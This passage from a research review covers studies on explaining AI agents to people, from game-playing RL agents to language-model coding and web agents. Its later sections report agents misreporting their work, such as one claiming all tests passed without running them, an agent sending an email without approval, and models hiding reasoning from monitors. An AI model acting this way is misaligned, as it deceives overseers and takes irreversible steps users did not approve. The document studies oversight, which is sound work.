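The follow-up also tested "distal" explanations, which add the later action that the current one makes possible (for example, the agent trains marines so that it can attack). People given these explanations predicted 60% of the moves in the combat game, and both analyses showed a clear advantage over no explanation.

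### Learning which colour is dangerous

Alabdulkarim and colleagues released their study of experiential explanations in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2025. In the study, a triangle has to reach a green square by going up or down past coloured shapes, some of which end the game. Participants didn't know which shapes were dangerous. The software made whichever route they predicted first the dangerous one, so every first guess was wrong and everyone had something to learn. The danger then stayed the same for two more rounds.

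The 81 participants were split into four groups. After each round, one group read an explanation, such as "going up feels safer", that also named the dangerous colour. The second group saw a heat map of the agent's values, the third saw average Q-values for the two routes, and the fourth saw only which way the agent had gone.

| Explanation | Predicted both later rounds correctly |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 (86%) |
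| Q-values | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The study set out research questions instead of hypotheses. The first was whether experiential explanations would help people predict the agent better than the alternatives would. People given them predicted significantly better than people given no explanation, but their lead over people given the heat map or Q-values was not significant. The second question was about satisfaction. Experiential explanations had the highest average ratings on everything except trust, but the only significant differences were some of those with the heat map or Q-values.

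More than half of the people without explanations got both answers right, presumably because they could learn something just from watching the agent avoid a colour once. The experiential explanation told people directly which colour to remember. That is a legitimate way for an explanation to help, but the test required little more than remembering the colour for two rounds.

People did use what they read. When they gave reasons for their predictions, 71% of the experiential group referred to the kind of information in their explanation, compared with 21% of the heat-map group and 28% of the Q-value group. Those two groups still relied heavily on what the agent had done before, and the Q-value group most often gave reasons about the goal, such as its distance.

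Alabdulkarim and colleagues also applied the method to a more complex setting, the survival game Crafter, using 15 models of different influences on the agent. They found that the models' combined values closely matched the agent's own, but they report no results from people using those explanations, so it remains unclear whether the method works for people in more complex settings.

### Finding out why the robot can't make coffee

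In the newest of these studies, people had to diagnose a failure instead of predicting a move. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people watched recordings of a simulated robot failing to make coffee in four kitchens that the researchers had altered. The recipes included strange ingredients such as lava, so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. For the 37 people in the treatment group, each snapshot also came with a generated image of what the agent had expected.

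Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images (37 people) | Correct without (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
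| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

All four hypotheses held. People with the images identified causes more accurately, were more satisfied, trusted the agent more and reported a lower mental workload. They also took no longer to do the task. The evidence for the trust result is the weakest (p ≈ .034). It would not remain significant after a correction for testing four hypotheses, but the other three results would.

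The first row is, I think, wrongly easy to overlook.

The robot had come to depend on an object that the recipe doesn't use. Someone who knows the recipe has no reason to suspect that object, so common sense leads to the wrong answer. Only the generated image gave people a way to discover the dependence, and most of them still missed it.

In the other rows, the images may have helped by letting people spot what had changed. Each robot knew only one kitchen, so a picture of what it expected was in effect a picture of that kitchen before anyone altered it. The control group never saw the original layout. An ordinary photograph of it might have helped them just as much, and a third group given that photograph could have tested this.

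Higher trust is also a questionable sign of success, because the robot failed in every recording. The trust questions were about "the tool" and the satisfaction questions were about the error reports, so people may have been rating the reports rather than the robot. The study suggests that users could correct a robot's behaviour by rearranging its surroundings, but participants didn't try this.

### Where the results agree and conflict

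| Study | Agent | Live or recorded | Explanation | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 124 people | Model-free tank | Fixed series of 14 decisions | Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither | Written description; next action | Both together improved descriptions; predictions inconsistent |
| Dodge and colleagues, 22 people | Tug-of-War players | Replay | Look-ahead tree or current options only | Statements that used the explanation | 48 against 20 |
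| Khanna and colleagues, 65 people | Model-based Tug-of-War player | Replay | Same tree, with or without the review | Bugs found | Review improved recall and precision |
| Madumal and colleagues, 120 people | Model-free StarCraft II player | Recorded | Causal chains | Next action; trust | Better predictions; no significant change in trust |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 81 people | Model-free grid navigator | Prepared episodes | Named sources of danger and reward | Next route | Better than no explanation; not clearly better than rivals |
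| *World Models*, 70 people | Model-based coffee-making robot | Recorded | Image of the expected scene | Cause of failure | 65% correct against 27% |

Every study that included a group without explanations found at least one kind of explanation that improved performance on some test. The successful explanations mostly pointed to things that people could see and name in the game, such as supply depots, a dangerous colour or a missing ingredient. Extra detail did not always help. The more detailed causal graph did no better than the simpler one, and people found the tank's full set of maps and bars tiring to use.

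Explanations helped people predict the StarCraft agent's actions but did not consistently help them predict the tank's. Differences between the tests could explain this. Madumal and colleagues gave people a short list of answers to choose from and based half of the questions on causal chains they had already seen, whereas the tank's next situation did not depend on the earlier explanations.

Workload rose with the combined explanations of the tank and fell with the images of the kitchen. People can quickly compare an image of what the robot expected with the real scene, but someone given 35 maps for each target first has to work out which ones matter. Trust rose only in the 2025 study, where it is least clear what people were trusting.

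The 2025 coffee study mainly adds to the earlier work evidence that an explanation can help people diagnose a learned agent's failure without a structured review. Khanna's participants had a harder task, because they searched a whole game for an unknown number of faults, while participants in the coffee study knew that something had gone wrong and chose from 16 possible answers.

The researchers kept these games small because they needed control, and some of the explanations work only at that size. Madumal and colleagues could draw a causal graph by hand for four actions and nine quantities. The triangle chose between two routes, and the coffee robot operated in only one kitchen. In a larger game, an equally short explanation would have to leave out much more, and people would be less likely to notice what was missing.

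None of the six studies let people use an explanation to change what the agent did next. The participants were students or online workers with a few minutes or hours to spend, and most of the researchers were testing methods they had developed themselves. The results support the claim that explanations computed from a working agent can teach people something true about it, but they give little basis for estimating how much an experienced operator would learn from explanations of a more complicated agent.

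## What happens when people work alongside an agent that explains itself?

In the StarCraft, tank and coffee experiments, the agent would have done the same thing whether or not anyone understood it. When people share a task with an agent, however, their next move depends on what they expect it to do. They also have their own work to do, and they soon see whether an explanation was right. Game studies that tested explanations under these conditions have had more mixed results.

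### A building partner in Minecraft

In the Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues, the house needed 89 blocks and fittings, such as stairs and fence gates. The robot could gather wood and stone, make tools and leave spare materials in a shared chest, but it couldn't build. The player couldn't send it messages.

The robot used two small decision trees. One inferred what the player was doing, such as building or chopping wood. The other used that inference and the state of the game to choose the robot's next job. Each tree applied two tests to reach one of four outputs. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot with 30 people to make the robot a good collaborator. The explanations were therefore short and certain to be true, which researchers can't count on with a learned policy.

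People saw one of three displays. The first gave no explanation, the second gave a short status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the third showed the whole tree with the current path highlighted. All three also showed the game from the robot's position.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game with each display in turn and answered questions whenever it paused.

| What the questions tested | Status message, compared with no explanation | Decision tree, compared with no explanation |
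|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Better (p < .05) | Better (p < .001) |
| Projection | No significant difference | Better (p < .05) |

The lack of any effect on perception makes sense, because everyone could already see what the robot saw. The gains on other measures are real but easy to overrate. Many comprehension questions were about whether the robot uses a particular fact, and the tree listed the facts it uses. The display went blank during the questions, so people had to remember the tree, but someone can remember a diagram without being able to use it. People were also only watching and had no other task.

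### Faster novices, slower experts

For the second experiment, Paleja and colleagues recruited 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each built the house alone, then three times with the robot, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told participants they would work with three different robots, although all three ran the same program.

The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with the status messages than with the tree or no explanation. The tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation, although it had been the better display for people who only watched. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them when both kinds were pooled.

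Half of the participants saw explanations of both the robot's choice of job and its guess about what they were doing. The other half saw explanations of only the choice of job. Experts who saw both were slower than experts who saw only one, while seeing both made no significant difference for novices.

The division into experts and novices needs some caution, because the researchers decided on it after looking at the data and the groups were small. The slowdown among experts also only just reached significance (p ≈ .044 from the reported test statistic). The division doesn't favour any particular display, since everyone used all three. Another team should set the dividing line in advance and test whether the pattern recurs.

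Paleja and colleagues suspect that the experts could already guess what such a helpful robot would do, so they spent time reading about it and learned little. That would explain why more information slowed them further. However, the researchers didn't test how well the builders could predict the robot's behaviour, so they can't confirm this.

Experts and novices gave similar ratings. People found the robot with the tree more intelligent than the one without explanations, felt closer to it and rated it more highly as a teammate. The robots were identical, so the display and what it revealed must have produced the difference. Ratings of workload, likeability and how smoothly the team worked did not differ significantly. The claim that explanations overloaded people therefore rests on people's build times, not on the workload they reported.

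### Letting people change the tree

In a follow-up, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) replaced the hand-written trees with learned ones. They trained agents for two kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked, then cut parts of the trees that could never affect a decision, which left only two or three possible outcomes. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each kitchen.

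One group saw the agent's tree between rounds, while another played with the same agent without seeing it. Seeing the tree gave no measurable benefit. The tree can't have distracted people from the game, because they studied it while the game was stopped. Perhaps they could learn such a simple policy just by playing, or perhaps groups of ten were too small to show a benefit.

A third group could edit the tree between rounds, for example by changing what the agent did when a pot was full. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, this group scored significantly higher than people who could only look at the tree, and its scores improved over the four rounds. In the other kitchen, where players had to pass ingredients across a barrier, editing produced no significant gain. So the tree was useful mainly for controlling the agent, and only in the kitchen where cooperation was optional.

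Another group worked with a neural network that gave no explanations. This group scored significantly higher than all the tree-based groups in the kitchen with the barrier, and higher than all but the editing group in the other kitchen. But the network was also a better player. In simulated games in the kitchen with optional cooperation, it averaged 295 points with its training partner, while the tree averaged 171. The result therefore doesn't show that people work better with an opaque agent. Still, a designer who chooses a readable policy may have to accept a weaker agent, and explanations would have to make up the difference before they produced any overall benefit.

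### A cook that announces its next job

Fernandes and Sardinha wanted to test live explanations from a trained agent that already played well. Their Overcooked agent announced the subtask its Manager network had chosen. Constant messages had overwhelmed people in the pilot, so the researchers limited the messages to four kinds of situation.

| Trigger | When it applied | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
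| Blocking | The player stood on the tile the agent was heading for, or one tile from its path | "Excuse me, I want to…" |
| Critical path | The agent chose a subtask essential to the soup, such as adding the last onion | "I'll…" |
| Distance | The agent had walked a set number of tiles since its last message | "I'm going to…" |
| Subtask change | The Manager switched to a different subtask | "Now I'll…" |

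With the six-second pause after each message, a player could receive at most 14 in an 80-second game, although the Manager made 800 choices.

In the main experiment, 38 people each played four games. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 saw explanations as text at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same words in a synthetic voice. The groups with explanations averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for the group without them (p = .136). The difference is about half the value of one soup, which usually earns 20 points.

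The study was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably, but its result still limits how much the explanations could have helped. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported figures, runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4.

Fernandes and Sardinha find the rate at which people improved more encouraging. Scores rose by an average of 9.3 points per game with explanations and 4.6 without (p = .087). They suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, even if not at first. The table shows why this is uncertain. Its last two columns are calculated from the other figures, assuming that each person's score is the average of their four games. The calculation works because a fitted straight line passes through the average at its midpoint.

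| Group | Average score | Gain per game | Fitted score in game 1 | Fitted score in game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (14 people) | 125 | 4.6 | 118 | 132 |
| Text (14 people) | 113 | 8.0 | 101 | 125 |
| Audio (10 people) | 116 | 11.2 | 99 | 133 |

The groups with explanations improved faster largely because they started with lower scores. By the fourth game, the audio group had caught up with the group that had no explanations, but the text group was still behind. In a longer study, the groups with explanations might have overtaken the group without them, but all three might equally have levelled off at the same score.

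The low start might mean that messages distract people who are still learning the game. This seems unlikely for the text group, because several of its members didn't notice the messages until later games, and one noticed them only in the last. Chance differences in skill may partly explain the low start, and a practice game before the explanations began would have helped to measure them.

Most participants were keen gamers, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Fernandes and Sardinha compare them to the Minecraft experts, but those experts had shown they were fast at the task itself, and someone can play many video games without being good at Overcooked. In the conference version of the paper, Fernandes and Sardinha call the patterns related to expertise preliminary.

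### When the agent does something else

The clearest result was in how people rated their bond with the agent as a working partner. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.65 without explanations, 4.26 with text explanations and 3.23 with audio. The difference between the groups remained significant after correction for the 13 scales tested (p = .003, against a threshold of .0038), but the text and no-explanation groups did not differ significantly from each other.

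Fernandes and Sardinha think a spoken announcement makes the agent seem like a reliable partner, and that people feel let down when it doesn't do what it announced. Because the Manager reconsiders its choice ten times a second, the agent could change course often. One participant reported that in the last two games the agent repeatedly announced A "and then did B or C". Another, who scored 120 in all four games, had expected to become better synchronised with the agent but felt that it got in the way more each time. By contrast, a participant whose agent never spoke wrote that they and the agent had become friends.

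This account is reasonable but remains a hypothesis, because the experiment varied how people received the messages, not how often the agent followed them. The participant who described A, B and C was in the text group, whose ratings were not significantly lower than those of people without explanations. The audio group had only ten people, so a few strong reactions could also have strongly affected its results.

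There are other possible causes. The voice came from each participant's own browser, and some people may have disliked it. Some of the text group also overlooked their messages, so the comparison between text and audio was partly between people who hardly noticed the explanations and people who did notice them. A better test would use the same voice with two agents, one that finishes every subtask it announces and one that often changes its plan.

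The Minecraft study gives the hypothesis some indirect support. The tree display improved people's ratings of the robot as a working partner, and the robot finished each job before choosing another, so "Chop Birch Wood" remained true until it had the wood. This is what we would expect if people judge an agent partly by whether it does what it announces, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

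Some players wanted more than reliable announcements. One complained that the agent could only guess what they wanted and that they couldn't tell it to act differently. However, in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), where people shared a real-time task with an agent driven by a language model, most participants thought talking added to their burden, and teams did worse when both sides could communicate.

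### Showing the next three moves

A much simpler display produced better results. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate network to predict an Overcooked agent's next three actions. The network learned from records of the agent playing with other agents and had no access to the agent's workings. During the game, the predictions appeared as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor. They covered only the next 0.6 seconds and didn't include reasons for the agent's actions.

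The 87 participants were split into three groups, which saw the network's predictions, random predictions or none. Each person played ten games, one with each of two agents in each of five kitchens. The network's predictions significantly improved scores in four of the five kitchens after correction for multiple tests. Random predictions did not improve them, so the benefit came from the information and not just from having something extra on screen.

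The exception was a kitchen called Clear Division, where one player could fill the pots while the other served. Their paths hardly crossed, so knowing the agent's next step helped little. Wang and colleagues point out that their more cooperative agent also had no notable advantage over the more self-centred one in this kitchen. Practice could also have contributed, because everyone played Clear Division last, after eight other games. But the predictions had helped in the kitchen just before it.

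The predictions were often wrong. They were less accurate with human partners than with artificial ones in eight of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen. In the worst case, the share of individual actions predicted correctly fell from 76% to 60%. Scores rose in that kitchen too, even though all three predicted actions would be right only about 22% of the time (0.6³) if errors were independent.

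One possible reason is that the display updated constantly, so a bad prediction could disappear almost at once. The written messages in the other Overcooked study stayed up for four seconds. The arrows also appeared where players were already looking, and the game ran at half the speed. The study was larger too, so it isn't possible to say which of these differences made explanations succeed in one study and not in the other.

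Wang and colleagues conclude that the predictions improved situation awareness, but their measure of it was perceived understanding, since they asked people how well they could predict their teammate's intentions. A player could use the arrows to avoid collisions without learning anything about the agent, much as a driver can follow a satnav without learning the route. Researchers could test for this by switching the arrows off for a final game and comparing the groups again.

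### Knowing when to take over

Sometimes a person's job is to let the agent work and step in when it is about to do badly, like someone supervising a self-driving car. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, set out this problem formally. The human "terminator" can interrupt the agent at any step, at a cost c, and then acts in its place for h steps. Ignoring what happens after those h steps, it is worth taking over when

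(expected reward if the person acts) − (expected reward if the agent acts) > c

Suppose the player loses 2 points for taking control of the soldier for ten moves. In open ground, the player would earn 6 points on average in that time and the soldier would earn 5, so the player should leave it alone. Near the bridge, the player would still average 6 points but the soldier only 1, so taking over gains 3 points after the penalty. To make this choice, the player needs to know where the soldier performs badly.

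Menkes and colleagues doubt that people can read an explanation of each moment and decide in time whether to intervene. They propose showing people a short set of clips beforehand. Software chooses the clips by training a program to imitate the agent from each candidate set and checking how well the program predicts the agent's actions in other clips. The assumption is that if a program can learn the agent's policy from a set of clips, a person can too.

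Their experiment tested only part of this proposal. The agent drove a simulated car on a highway. The researchers had deliberately given it a flaw in the leftmost lane, where it followed a crude policy of only accelerating or only slowing down. After watching five clips, 160 people saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. People whose clips scored high on the imitation test chose better than those whose clips scored low (p = .02).

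No participant took control of a moving car or faced a penalty for doing so. Participants had to pick one scene from each pair, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have intervened too often or too rarely, which is the problem the proposal is meant to solve. Because everyone saw clips of some kind, the result doesn't show how much better the chosen clips are than no clips.

In a pilot, people who saw clips that included crashes tended to match the agent with other crash scenes, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. A program learning from the same clips wouldn't necessarily give crashes this extra weight, so the clips that best teach a program may not work best for people.

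### Why a true explanation can still slow people down

The novices in Minecraft seem to have gained enough from a short message to make up for the time spent reading it, but not enough from a decision tree. For experts, even the short message may not have been worth the time if it told them what they already expected.

Researchers can't tell these two causes apart by only comparing players with and without explanations, because neither distracting nor redundant messages make the team faster. Adding a placebo group would help measure how much attending to messages slows players down. Asking players to predict the silent agent's behaviour before they see any explanations would show how much they already know. Workload questionnaires are not a good substitute, since they showed no significant difference in Minecraft even where building times did.

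Explaining less as people learn could reduce both distraction and redundancy. Broken expectations are harder to fix in the interface, because a player who has stopped believing the messages may ignore the accurate ones too. A system could withhold announcements of actions it is unlikely to carry out, but it would first need to estimate which actions those are. The cook had no such estimate, and neither it nor the Minecraft robot tracked what the player already knew.

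## What changes when the agent is built on a language model?

The Minecraft robot chose its next job with a decision tree, and researchers wrote the messages that announced it. In an agent built on a large language model, the same model chooses the actions and writes the messages. It reads the request, writes a plan, sends commands to other software such as a web browser or code editor, reads the results and writes a summary. People use these agents to write code, search the web and send email.

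Researchers no longer need a separate method to turn the agent's decisions into sentences. But the model writes just as fluently about things it didn't do, so participants can't tell from the quality of the prose whether an explanation is true.

The tasks are also longer than a round of Overcooked. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the transcripts averaged about 460 entries. Few participants would read all of that, so researchers have to decide what to show them.

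Repeating a study is harder too. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that output can vary even at the setting meant to remove this randomness, and that a provider can change a model without changing its name. The provider may also withdraw the model, and a team that rents it can't keep a copy as it could with an agent it trained itself.

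### Four things people can read

| What people see | Who or what writes it | How it relates to the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| A plan beforehand | The model | Can guide later actions, but the agent may depart from it |
| A running log | The software around the model | Records the actions but gives no reasons |
| Written reasoning | The model, between actions | Can influence the next action, but may omit what really drove it |
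| An account afterwards | The model | Comes too late to have influenced the actions |

In the coding sessions with an identifiable plan, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. Abandoning a step can be appropriate, since an agent that finds a file missing should change its plan. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan. But a participant who has read only the plan may misunderstand what the agent did.

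A log of commands is the most reliable of the four, but people have to work out the reasons for the agent's actions themselves. Many interfaces mix the log with the model's descriptions, which can be wrong. In one study of a web agent, a participant believed a description that listed three items as added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two.

There is little evidence on whether an agent's written reasoning reflects how it reached its decisions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two 2023 papers which found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. Those papers covered single answers rather than long tasks, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich didn't check this for their coding agents. Models can also learn in training to leave out written reasoning that a monitor would object to.

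Researchers could test an agent's stated reason by changing the situation and running the agent again. Suppose an agent writes that it chose a hotel because it was cheap. Researchers could first raise the price, then restore it and move the hotel from the top of the list to the bottom. If only the move changes the agent's choice, price was not the real reason. The choice can vary even when nothing changes, so they would need to run each version many times. None of the four main human studies described below included such a test, so the reasoning that participants read may not have reflected the agent's actual reasons.

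They may not have been reading all of the model's reasoning either. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and that text was typically about 40 characters long, which suggests that the tools had stored summaries.

The agents' final reports referred to only about 9% of their actions, but this sounds worse than it is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim in a report to at most one action. A typical report made four claims, which could cover no more than 7% of a typical session's 59 actions however good the report was. (The average is higher because some sessions were short.)

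False claims are a more serious problem. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found a supporting action in the log for only 36. They had drawn the sample from several categories of claim, so this proportion isn't an estimate for all reports. In one case, an agent reported that all the tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them.

Reports also resembled the plan more closely when the agent had departed from it (a correlation of 0.55). Someone who read both the plan and the report might be reassured that they agreed, although neither matched the log. But the comparison used only six broad types of action, so a report could resemble the plan without containing a false statement. Part of the correlation may also come from how the researchers built the measures, because a log that lacks a common type of action will look unlike both the plan and the report.

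### Trusting a plan that looks right

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks. The assistant worked in a simulation, so no money changed hands. It first wrote a step-by-step plan. About half the participants could edit the plan, and about half could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried it out. Crossing these two kinds of control produced four groups, with both, one or neither.

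Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws that were easy to miss. For example, one plan put two currency transactions into a single step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome.

The table covers the 63 people who had no control at either stage. The trust figures for flawed plans are 100% minus the share of people who distrusted those plans.

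| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

In a study by He and colleagues, trust hardly changed from task to task, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when people trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups averaged 50% or 51% on this measure, which is what someone who trusted every plan would score. Letting people edit the plan did not improve their judgement of it.

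He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible, which fits the currency task well but not the credit card task. The researchers considered the credit card plan flawed, but it usually worked, so the 79% who trusted it to give a correct outcome had reason to. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant usually then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Researchers who ask people whether a plan will work should compare the answers with how often it works over many runs, as well as with an expert's opinion of the text.

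Giving people control had mixed effects. Editing plans raised success on the currency task from 0% to 10–13%, but it made plans that were already correct worse on average. Checking each action raised success on the trip task from 3–6% to 22–23%. Across all six tasks, people with both kinds of control succeeded 56% of the time, against 54% for people with neither. Control also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence.

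The researchers varied how much control people had over the assistant, but not the explanation. Everyone worked with a plan, so the study can't show that the plans increased people's trust in the assistant.

### Regretting what the agent did

An agent can also do a task well and still upset the person who asked for it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The agent ran live, using made-up documents and a test email account, and a chat window showed its actions and reasoning. After each task, the students rated it on several scales from 1 to 5.

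| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check coursework before submission | Moderate | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

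All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", where people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust because an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than because the stakes are high. They acknowledge that the email and coursework tasks differ in too many ways to establish this. The coursework task is also a weak comparison because the agent did nothing irreversible. It only identified the right file, which the student still had to submit.

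Regret about the action is also hard to separate from doubts about the work. Students rated the email the least successful of the five results (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others). The task was to draft and send it, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still expected a final check. The researchers inferred regret from written comments and ratings rather than asking about it directly.

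Every student used the same display, so the study can't show whether it helped. An obvious next experiment would give half of the students a preview of the email. This would give them back the final decision, but participants in He's study readily approved flawed plans, so the preview might remove the regret without helping students catch many mistakes.

### Checking a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the explanation itself. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

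In the first study, people used the live agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of recorded runs. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the difference may not be due to the design. People's written explanations are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the price there.

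In the third study, a controlled comparison, each participant judged eight answers from recorded runs of an agent using GPT-5, half of which were wrong. Participants saw four answers in the ordinary display and four in a version that added a checklist linked to the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was mistaken, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met appeared with a green tick.

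| | Ordinary display | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the published percentages and the number of participants. People caught no extra errors with the checklist. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. The checklist mainly made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

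That last result needs to be replicated, because it is based on 11 judgements with each display and the 95% confidence interval for the effect only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations). The time saving is even less certain. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

This is the only one of the four main studies here that varied the explanation in a controlled comparison, and it used recorded runs, handmade checklists and 12 people. There is therefore very little evidence about whether explanations that a language-model agent writes itself help people supervise it.

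### Errors that nothing points to

People may not look closely at an explanation unless something has gone visibly wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, had a fault that failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent fault that passed them in two. Participants were warned in the introduction that the checks covered only basic functions.

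People readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults, and in 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may also have contributed.

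A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the drop could be much smaller in a larger group.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a fault also takes time, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more faults.

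The researchers varied the faults, and the agent's messages were only part of the interface. Even so, passing checks seem to have served as a kind of explanation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) likewise reports that some professional developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

People can also supervise an agent less as a session goes on. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people planned work with a language model. They often checked intermediate results early but did so less in the second half, as they hurried to finish. Their trust was 3.6 out of 7 before the task and 5.5 during it, but the first rating was about language models in general and the second about this system, so the change of question may explain part of the rise. In a short experiment, researchers could miss the decline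 in checking and overestimate how carefully people would read an agent's explanations at work.

### Making the study repeatable

Researchers should request a dated version of the model, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did for their analysis, because a general name may point to a newer model next month. The provider could still withdraw that version. A model they can download and keep is safer, although it may behave differently from the product people use. Researchers should also run all the experimental groups over the same period. If participants without explanations take part in March and those with them in April, a model update in between could look like an effect of the explanations.

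**Replaying a recorded run** lets everyone judge the same behaviour, as in the checklist experiment. Participants can also intervene to a limited extent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on manipulative web pages by watching a playback, which they let continue to show approval or skipped to show disagreement. But a recording can't respond to a correction, so participants can't redirect the agent. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that trust built up while people inspected, questioned and redirected an agent step by step.

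**Several runs per task.** One recording may be unusually easy or hard to check, and recruiting more people won't fix that. Suppose each participant reviews one run, and researchers want to estimate the average percentage of errors people catch. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points and between people with one of 20, then

standard error = √(10² ÷ number of runs + 20² ÷ number of people)

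With one run, the standard error is 10.2 points for 100 people and 10.0 for 1,000. With ten runs and 100 people, it falls to 3.7. These figures use invented standard deviations, but the pattern holds whenever runs differ. Researchers should choose the runs at random or by a rule they set in advance, or they will be tempted to keep the ones that read well.

**Planted errors.** Because Dissanayake and colleagues used silent faults, they had a known answer for every task, which is seldom possible with natural errors. In a study of explanations, though, if researchers changed the code after the agent had finished, the agent's report would no longer match the code. The error should instead come from the agent's input, such as a false price on a web page, as it did with the robot scout's faulty camera. Some tasks should contain no error, so that researchers can also see how often people reject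 good work.

Researchers should save the prompts, the model version, every command and result, and exactly what each participant saw. For a web agent, they also need copies of the pages, because details such as prices can change. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat their analysis on agents that do other kinds of work, but one public dataset they considered contained only each action's type and screen position. It included none of the agents' own words, so there were no plans or reports to compare with the actions.

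## When can a cheaper test stand in for a full study?

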